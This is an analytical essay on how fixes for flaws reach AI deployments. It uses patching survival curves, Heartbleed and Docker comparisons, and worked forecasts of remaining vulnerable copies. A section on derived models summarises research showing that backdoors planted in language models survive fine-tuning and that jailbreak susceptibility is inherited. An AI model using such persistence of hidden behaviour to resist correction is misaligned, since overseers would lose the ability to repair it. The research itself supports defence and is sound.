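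Nappa and colleagues do not count how often computers become vulnerable again after a fix, but a simple model shows why it could matter. Suppose vulnerable deployments get the fix at a rate $h$ per day and repaired ones lose it at a rate $r$ per day. The vulnerable share settles where the two flows are equal, at

$$v = \frac{r}{h + r}$$

If each day 2.3% of vulnerable deployments get the fix and 0.1% of repaired ones lose it, the vulnerable share settles at about 4% and stays there. Repeated scans would show a plateau, even though every deployment eventually gets the fix.

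The Docker data contain a rough measure of such reversals. Maintainers later undid 774 of 20,461 moves to another base version, or about 4%, in some cases because the application did not work with the new base. Not all of these reversals brought back a flaw, but one that does brings it back for everyone who downloads the image, so relapses can come in clusters, as fixes do.

### What a derived model inherits

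Some open AI models are derived from others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its developer took another model's weights and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with other weights, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. An exact or compressed copy probably has nearly all the flaws of the original. It is less clear how many remain after further training, or fine-tuning.

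Some weaknesses in a base model persist after fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit their base model's susceptibility to prompts that defeat its safeguards. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), harmful behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted hidden flaws in Qwen3-8B, an open model, then fine-tuned it again without using any knowledge of them. In 115 experiments, this fine-tuning erased about 56% of the flaws, altered or weakened others, and left about one in seven fully intact. A further round removed nearly all of the remaining flaws, though traces of some stayed inside the model. When a model had several hidden flaws, the first round erased only about 36% of them.

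The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues designed their later training as a defence that might overwrite hidden behaviour, whereas the clean data in *Malice in Agentland* served only to teach the model a task. A developer who adapts a model for customer service is also teaching it a task, so the higher persistence is probably the better guide. Neither study reports how often derived models on public sites carry such flaws. Both concern planted flaws, and accidental ones may behave differently.

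Fine-tuning can also weaken a base model's safeguards. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) traced part of this effect to ordinary features of the training data, such as the length and tone of the examples. Two companies that fine-tune the same model can therefore end up with different weaknesses, even if neither intends to change its safeguards.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured how much public derivatives differ. They tested eight relatives of a small Llama model and four of a small Qwen model on 15 benchmarks. The Llama group averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than the official chat version, but it includes the raw model from before the developer's safety training, which is not a derivative of the chat version. The other seven averaged 3.1 points lower and ranged from 14 points worse to 6 points better. In the Qwen group, average safety hardly changed, though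 individual models ranged from 13 points worse to 18 points better, and all four refused more harmless requests.

In the variance formula, this means that the correlation between derivatives in having a flaw is somewhere between zero and one and probably varies by flaw, though nobody appears to have estimated it. It also makes the starting population hard to count. After Heartbleed, a scanner could check each server for the flaw, but with a family of models, somebody would have to test every derivative. A list of everything descended from the flawed base would include some models that had lost the flaw, as well as any that had gained new weaknesses in training.

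Even a test can fail to settle whether a deployment has the fix. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that safety scores changed, often substantially, even with the same training data, depending on details such as the random seed used in training or the randomness setting used to generate answers. A survival curve requires each deployment to be classified as fixed or not fixed on each date. If a deployment's score fluctuates around the threshold, the deployment will seem to gain and lose the fix when nothing has changed.

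### One repair for a whole family

A derived container can pick up a fix within a day because a machine can repeat the build. Derived models have no such mechanism. If the developer fine-tuned all the weights, the result is a separate file that no longer refers to the base. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that sits on top of an unchanged base. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns against replacing that base, because the adapter has to run on the exact version it was trained on and its behaviour on any other is undefined. A merged model is even harder to repair because it inherits from each of its sources separately.

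Each owner of a derivative therefore has to repeat the training on the repaired base, and some may no longer have the data or may have moved on to other projects. In Banyongrakkul and colleagues' study of Python projects, only 12% of the model changes with a stated reason were responses to upstream events, which include incompatible libraries and new licence terms as well as updated models. Without automatic rebuilding, derivatives are probably more like the Docker images whose base had reached its end of life than those still receiving updates.

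Owners could avoid the retraining with a repair that can be added to any model in the family. Han and Takahashi calculate a small correction once from the official chat model and load it onto the model's derivatives. In the Llama group, it raised safety scores by 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had lowered them. It recovered 55% of the loss in the Llama group and 36% in the Qwen group, averaged over safety, misuse in cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. Some versions of the correction made models refuse more harmless requests or answer fewer questions correctly, especially in the Qwen group. The tests used fixed prompts, and Han and Takahashi do not claim that the correction withstands attackers who adapt to it.

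*SafeGene* (2026) tested another reusable adapter on five model families and four tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time against the original models, 39.9% after fine-tuning and 28.4% once the adapter was in place. Accuracy on the models' tasks stayed at 90%.

Both methods could save owners most of the work, which would raise the hazard of patching. Neither makes owners act together, because each owner still has to hear about the correction and load it. The methods also don't fix a model as completely as a patch fixes a server. If attacks still succeed 28% of the time, a researcher has to decide what success rate counts as safe before drawing a survival curve.

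Fine-tuning may also undo a repair. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined small edits that change particular facts a model has learned, and found that later fine-tuning erased some of them. Training only the edited layers erased more than training the whole model. The edits changed factual knowledge, so applying the result to safety repairs is an inference. If it does carry over, a developer could bring back the flaw by adapting a repaired model to a new task. The derivative would be vulnerable from its first day, and nobody would list it as an old version.

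### One switch for everyone

The table shows how much different kinds of AI deployments depend on each other. The entries for hosted models follow from how providers operate those models, and the entries for derivatives are based on the experiments above.

| Deployments | Have the flaw | Get the fix | Face attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications on an automatically updated hosted model | together | together | together |
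| Applications pinned to one hosted version | together | separately, until retirement | together |
| Model servers run by one company | mostly together | often together | together, if attackers can reach them |
| Separately run copies of one open model | together | separately | one attack may work on all |
| Fine-tuned derivatives of one model | partly together | separately, if at all | attacks often carry over |

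The combination in the fourth row is the worst for defenders, because attackers need to find a flaw only once, while the fix has to reach every owner. Central control removes that disadvantage, but one slow decision then leaves everyone exposed.

Heartbleed provides examples of both. Google patched its own servers on 21 March 2014, the day one of its engineers found the flaw and 17 days before the public heard of it. CloudFlare, which handles web traffic for many sites, received a private warning and patched a week before the announcement, so its customers were safe without doing anything. The makers of Ubuntu, a popular variant of Linux, had no advance warning, so people who relied on them for updates could not start patching until they had prepared a package. Minotavar had as much control over its servers as CloudFlare had over its own, but it left roughly 370,000 of them vulnerable for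 two weeks.

Central control therefore reduces average exposure only if the party in control repairs flaws quickly. On the curve $30/(30+t)$, separate deployers are vulnerable for an average of 77 days in the first year, so customers of a hosted model are worse off only if the provider takes longer than that to repair it. Providers can also fail in other ways, for instance by deciding that a flaw is not worth repairing, and their customers may be unable to repair it themselves.

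The cost of acting for everyone can also make a central party hesitate. After Heartbleed, CloudFlare had to decide whether to revoke its customers' certificates in case somebody had stolen the keys. It expected traffic from the longer revocation lists to cost about $400,000 a month more. Once it went ahead, GlobalSign, which had issued the certificates, revoked more than 56,000 in two days, half of all its certificates visible in the scans. Among vulnerable popular sites that had replaced their certificates, only 19% had revoked the old ones within a month.

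Average exposure also doesn't measure the risk that many deployments will fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 10% chance of being vulnerable on the day an attack begins. If they are independent, about 100 will be vulnerable, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If one provider controls them all, there is a 90% chance that none are vulnerable and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. The expected number is 100 either way. The difference hardly matters if the flaw only makes chatbots rude. But if the deployments are hospital systems that could cover for each other, 1,000 failures on one day are much worse than 100 failures on each of ten days, and it may be worth accepting a somewhat higher average exposure to avoid simultaneous failures.

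Attacks can also create dependence between deployers who share nothing else. Durumeric and colleagues recorded attempts to exploit Heartbleed from almost 700 sources, starting within a day of the announcement. Only a handful seemed to be scanning the whole internet, so a few attackers largely determined when an obscure server was first attacked. News of an attack then reaches everybody at about the same time, and many administrators respond in the same week.

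In the variance formula, such a wave turns the whole population into one cluster, so $m = N$. With $p = 0.3$ and a correlation of only 0.01 between any two deployments, the standard deviation then never falls below 4.6 percentage points, however many deployments there are and even if each has a different owner.

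## Forecasting: a worked estimate of how many vulnerable deployments remain

Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in a model and wants to know how many of the model's 10,000 deployments will still be vulnerable after a month and after a year. The fix reaches deployments by different routes, and no single survival curve fits them all, so we estimate the number for each route and add them up. The inputs below are illustrative, and most are not based on measurements of AI systems.

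### Four groups and two curves

Of the 10,000 deployments, 4,000 call a hosted model by a name that the provider switches to the repaired model on day 0. Another 1,000 call a pinned version, which keeps the flaw until the provider retires it on day 60. Operators manage 4,000 copies themselves, and half of these have the fix after 45 days. The last 1,000 are derived copies, such as fine-tuned models. The owners of 500 of them never install a fix, and the other 500 follow the same curve as the self-managed copies.

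If $S(t)$ is the survival function of the self-managed copies, the number of deployments still vulnerable on day $t$ is

$$V(t) = 1000\,p(t) + 500 + 4500\,S(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is 1 before day 60 and 0 from then on. The 4,500 combines the self-managed copies with the derived copies that behave like them.

An exponential curve with a 45-day median is $S(t) = 2^{-t/45}$. Gamma frailty with $\theta = 2$ and the same median gives $S(t) = (1 + t/15)^{-1/2}$. On day 30 the frailty curve is at $3^{-1/2}$, or 0.577, so 2,598 of the 4,500 are still vulnerable. Adding the 1,000 pinned deployments and the 500 that never get a fix brings the total to 4,098. The exponential curve is at 0.630 on day 30, which gives a total of 4,335.

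| Day | Pinned | Never fixed | Other 4,500, frailty | Other 4,500, exponential | Total, frailty | Total, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,598 | 2,835 | 4,098 | 4,335 |
| 90 | 0 | 500 | 1,701 | 1,125 | 2,201 | 1,625 |
| 365 | 0 | 500 | 894 | 16 | 1,394 | 516 |
| 1,825 | 0 | 500 | 406 | 0 | 906 | 500 |

The two forecasts differ by only 6% after a month, but after a year the exponential total is 63% lower. Of the 516 deployments in that total, 500 are derived copies assumed never to get a fix, so the total comes almost entirely from that assumption.

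### Exposure over the first year

Under the frailty curve, the average self-managed copy is vulnerable in the first year for

$$\int_0^{365}\left(1+\frac{t}{15}\right)^{-1/2}dt = 30\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{365}{15}}-1\right) \approx 121 \text{ days}$$

and under the exponential for about 65 days. Multiplying by the size of each group gives the exposure-days, here rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Group | Frailty | Exponential |
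|---|---|---|
| Hosted, replaced on day 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinned until day 60 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Self-managed | 484,000 | 259,000 |
| Derived, same curve as self-managed | 60,000 | 32,000 |
| Derived, never fixed | 183,000 | 183,000 |
| Total | 787,000 | 534,000 |

Derived copies are a tenth of the deployments but account for 31% of the exposure under the frailty curve. Pinned deployments, also a tenth, account for only 8% because the provider retires their version after two months.

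### New installations, shutdowns and clusters

Operators may also install the flawed version after the fix is out. Suppose they install five such copies a day, and each copy follows the self-managed curve from its own installation date. A copy installed $u$ days ago is still vulnerable with probability $S(u)$, so the number of vulnerable late arrivals on day $t$ is

$$5\int_0^t S(u)\,du$$

This adds 605 deployments on day 365 under the frailty curve and 323 under the exponential. The exponential number then levels off at about 325, because operators fix old copies as fast as they install new ones. Under the frailty curve the mean time to fix is infinite, so the number keeps growing and would reach about 1,500 after five years, compared with 906 deployments still vulnerable from the original population.

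Shutdowns, by contrast, lower the forecast. If owners switch off 0.2% of the self-managed and derived copies each day, vulnerable or not, 48% of the copies are still running after a year. The frailty forecast for day 365 then falls from 1,394 to 672, and the exposure from 787,000 to 609,000 exposure-days. By that day, owners have fixed about 3,230 copies and switched off about 1,100 others that were still vulnerable. Counting those shutdowns as fixes would overstate the number of fixes by about a third.

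This calculation assumes that shutdowns are unrelated to patching speed. Forgotten machines probably violate that assumption, since nobody patches them or switches them off. If many of the slowest copies are on such machines, shutdowns will shrink the tail less than estimated here.

Clustered updating makes all these numbers less certain. Suppose ten companies each run 400 of the self-managed copies, and all copies within a company share one frailty. About 795 self-managed copies should still be vulnerable after a year, with a standard deviation of about 400, compared with 25 if 4,000 independent operators ran them. With ten companies, a year-end total anywhere between about 1,000 and 1,800 would be unsurprising, even if every input were correct.

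### When fixes keep coming

A copy that has one fix can soon lack the next. Let serious fixes come out at random times, at an average rate of $r$ per day, and let an operator install the latest release every $\tau$ days. Immediately after an update, the copy has every available fix. The probability that at least one new fix has come out $s$ days later is $1-e^{-rs}$. Averaging this over the time between updates gives the long-run share of time during which the copy lacks an available fix:

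$$E = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\left(1-e^{-rs}\right)ds = 1-\frac{1-e^{-r\tau}}{r\tau}$$

If a serious fix comes out every 30 days, a copy is exposed 11% of the time if its operator updates weekly, 37% if monthly and 68% if every 90 days. For ordinary software, CISO Platform, citing Verizon's data, reports that the median organisation had 16 known exploited flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. That is one every 23 days across the whole organisation, not per machine.

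OpenClaw's advisories described nearly two serious flaws a day. At two a day, even an operator who updated every morning would be exposed 57% of the time, and one who updated weekly, 93% of the time. The true shares are lower, because one release often contains many fixes.

Many operators have no schedule. If an operator updates at random times with a constant hazard $h$, each new fix acts like a relapse in the earlier model of deployments that lose their fix, so the exposed share is again $r/(h+r)$. With a 45-day half-life and a fix every 30 days, this is 68%. Averaging the formula over operators with gamma frailty gives 66%, so the shape of the curve hardly matters when fixes are this frequent. With one fix a year, the share is 15% with a constant hazard and 29% with frailty. Slow operators cause most of that difference, but when fixes come monthly, typical operators are also exposed most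 of the time.

The averages hide large differences between operators. Under gamma frailty with monthly fixes, about a quarter of operators would be exposed more than 90% of the time.

### How soon attacks start

Most flaws are never exploited in a known attack. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) found evidence of exploitation within a year for 921 of 25,159 published flaws, or 3.7%. For the other flaws, exposure-days measure a risk that apparently led to no harm.

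Attackers who exploit a flaw often start either immediately or after a long delay. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that joined the company's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, evidence of exploitation dates from the day the flaw's CVE record appeared or earlier. The evidence came within a month after that day for another 15%, and more than a year after it for 30%, when only the deployments in the tail of the survival curve would still be unpatched.

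The median delay in these data fell to 80 days from 120 in 2025, but attackers may not have become faster. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% in six months, so attackers had more new flaws to choose from. That alone would lower the median age of the flaws they start to exploit.

Other measurements put the start of attacks much earlier. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploitation in 2025 began a mean of seven days before the patch. In 2018 it began a mean of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* cites a median time to exploitation that fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024.

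These figures conflict partly because they measure different things. Kutscher's is a mean delay measured from the patch, so a few flaws that attackers used for months beforehand can make it negative. VulnCheck measures from the CVE record, which for Ollama's memory leak appeared more than two months after the fix. A forecast of exposure after a fix needs delays measured from the fix, including cases in which the attack came first.

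Attacks on AI software have started within hours of a security advisory. Sysdig ran a decoy server with LMDeploy, a program that serves language models, and recorded the first exploit attempt 12.5 hours after an advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, though the project's own page had shown an advisory three days earlier. Sysdig also reported that attackers tried to exploit Langflow, an agent framework, about 20 hours after its advisory. SC Media reports that attackers targeted LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and model providers, within 36 hours.

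The Hacker News (2026) quotes Sysdig's view that critical flaws in AI infrastructure are now attacked this quickly however few people use the software. The three cases became news because the attacks came so quickly, so they cannot be used to estimate a typical delay. VulnCheck's list includes 28 flaws in AI products, but its published figures do not include a median delay for them.

AI agents can also speed up the attacker's preparation. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, describes an attacker who used agents to exploit two flaws in a print-management program. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in under four hours, and the agents compromised at least 440 servers. The four hours are counted from when the attacker started work, not from disclosure or the fix.

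In the worked example, about 5,860 deployments are still vulnerable to an attack on day 1 under the frailty curve, and 5,930 under the exponential. For an attack on day 80, the numbers are about 2,290 under the frailty curve and 1,810 under the exponential. The difference grows if the attacks continue, because the year after day 80 contains 482,000 exposure-days under the frailty curve, compared with 227,000 under the exponential.

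VulnCheck cites new CISA guidance to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. About 5,600 of the deployments would still be vulnerable on day three under the frailty curve.

### Models of patching and attack

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* combined the two sides in 2022 by multiplying the share of systems still unpatched by the probability that an exploit exists. Its patching delay has two parts. A Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.57 and a scale of 18.2 days describes how long vendors take to write a patch, for the 22% of patches that come out after the flaw is public. An exponential with a mean of 144 days describes how long users then take to install it. The probability that an exploit exists after $t$ days is

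$$0.135\,t^{0.349}\,e^{-0.00079t}$$

In this model, the share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% on day 55 and falls to 8.5% after a year. Writing patches faster has little effect because installation takes most of the time. Installing them faster helps much more, and instant exploits would increase that share considerably. Recent attacks on AI software are closer to the instant-exploit scenario than to the paper's baseline.

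The low figure after a year depends on the assumption of an exponential curve. Jacobs and colleagues cite data from almost 300 companies with the same median installation time of about 100 days, but these companies needed 392 days to fix 75% of vulnerabilities. With a constant hazard, they would have needed 200 days. Under gamma frailty, the ratio of the 75% time to the median is $2^\theta + 1$, so a ratio of 3.92 gives $\theta \approx 1.5$. With that curve, about 20% of systems would be exploitable after a year, even if every patch were available from the start.

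In newer models, defenders have a limited capacity to patch flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* treats open flaws as a queue that shrinks when defenders patch a flaw or attackers exploit it. In one example, AI makes flaw discovery, attacks and patching four times as fast. The queue's typical length stays the same, but successful exploits also quadruple, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If patching does not speed up, they rise to 13.23.

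These rates are only a rough guide, because they do not balance. In the first case, five flaws arrive per unit of time, but patches and exploits together remove fewer than five. The paper's heavy-tailed data measure how long open-source projects took to write fixes, not how long users took to install them. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) uses a similar queue to estimate a defender's effective number of patching agents, which few outsiders could observe directly.

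*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models exploitation in which attackers can attract other attackers. A flaw lasts until defenders have discovered it and worked through their patching queue, and both delays are exponentially distributed. If the number of attackers grows at a net rate $\kappa$, the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only when $\kappa$ is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate.

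In their baseline, $\kappa$ is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20, which gives 34 expected exploits. When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, $\kappa$ rises to 0.55 but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

With a heavy tail, the expected number of exploits would be infinite for every positive $\kappa$, however small. This is because the model assumes that the number of attackers can grow forever. Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which attackers gradually lose interest. In that version, the expected number stays finite even if nobody ever fixes the flaw.

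*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) defines the dangerous period as the time to a fix minus the time to a reliable exploit, or zero if the fix comes first. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems and suggests that segmenting a network can limit the spread of attacks more than faster patching does. But in the published comparison, with discovery eight times as fast as normal, doubling patching capacity left a lower risk score (0.66) than segmentation did (0.83).

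*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models attackers who adapt to the order in which defenders patch. If real attackers do this, a forecast based on past attacks could be wrong even if its patching curve is right.

### Testing the curves on public counts

Qualys's data on company networks provide a test for ordinary software. Suppose an analyst knows only two numbers for each year, the share of records that companies had fixed before CISA listed the flaw (which Abbasi gives as 16.6% for 2024 and 12.1% for 2025) and the share still open on day 28. These two numbers determine each curve, with $\theta$ kept at 2 for the frailty curve. The table compares the resulting forecasts with the actual share open.

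| Days after listing | 2024, actual | Frailty | Exponential | 2025, actual | Frailty | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 47.1% | 62.9% | 68.1% | 57.6% | 69.8% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 15.6% | 2.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 7.9% | almost 0 | 9.0% | 10.5% | almost 0 |

The exponential fits better in the first week, and the frailty curve fits much better from the third month on. A frailty curve's hazard is highest on day 0, whereas companies that test updates or install them on a schedule patch little at first. Frailty with $\theta = 2$ also overestimates the 2024 tail by about half. In the worked example, the exponential is therefore probably closer for the first weeks, and the true number remaining after a year may be somewhat below the frailty total of 1,394.

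Public counts of AI software, including Ollama and OpenClaw, don't allow such a test. LeakIX found about 1,000 Ollama servers that still had the 2024 flaw 21 months after the fix. With a 45-day median and 1,000 vulnerable servers on the day of the fix, the frailty curve reproduces this count if about five more vulnerable servers appeared each day, and the exponential does if about 15 did. Without any new ones, the exponential would need 19 million vulnerable servers at the start, which is impossible given how few servers scanners found in 2024.

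### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the frailty forecast at a time.

| Change | Vulnerable on day 365 | Exposure-days in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,394 | 787,000 |
| Exponential curve | 516 | 534,000 |
| Median of 90 days instead of 45 | 1,740 | 952,000 |
| Retirement on day 180 instead of 60 | 1,394 | 907,000 |
| Owners never fix any derived copy | 1,795 | 909,000 |
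| 2,000 of the hosted deployments are self-managed instead | 1,791 | 1,029,000 |

The shape of the curve has the largest effect on the number left after a year. Doubling the median raises that number by only a quarter because many of the remaining deployments are in the slow tail or never get a fix. The split between hosted and self-managed deployments affects exposure-days about as much as the curve's shape does.

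Only the inputs for hosted models are based on good AI data, because providers announce when they switch a model name to a new model or retire an old version. The 45-day median comes from Windows programs between 2008 and 2012, and the evidence for $\theta$ comes from company networks. There appear to be no published measurements of how many AI deployments belong to each group, how often operators install old versions after a fix, or how often they shut down vulnerable copies.

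The assumption that owners never fix half of the derived copies is a guess. Java libraries in Maven are a distant comparison. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* found that the mean time from a flaw's introduction to its repair rose from 215 days in the library with the flaw to 2,075 days ten levels down the chain of dependencies. The mean delay at any one level was at most 146 days, so most of that time was spent waiting for repairs further up the chain. If owners of the 500 fixable derived copies had to wait 100 days for a repaired base model, the total would rise by about 39,000 exposure-days, or 5%.

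Providers could fill one of these gaps from their own logs, which record how many customers call a pinned version and how many call a name that updates automatically.
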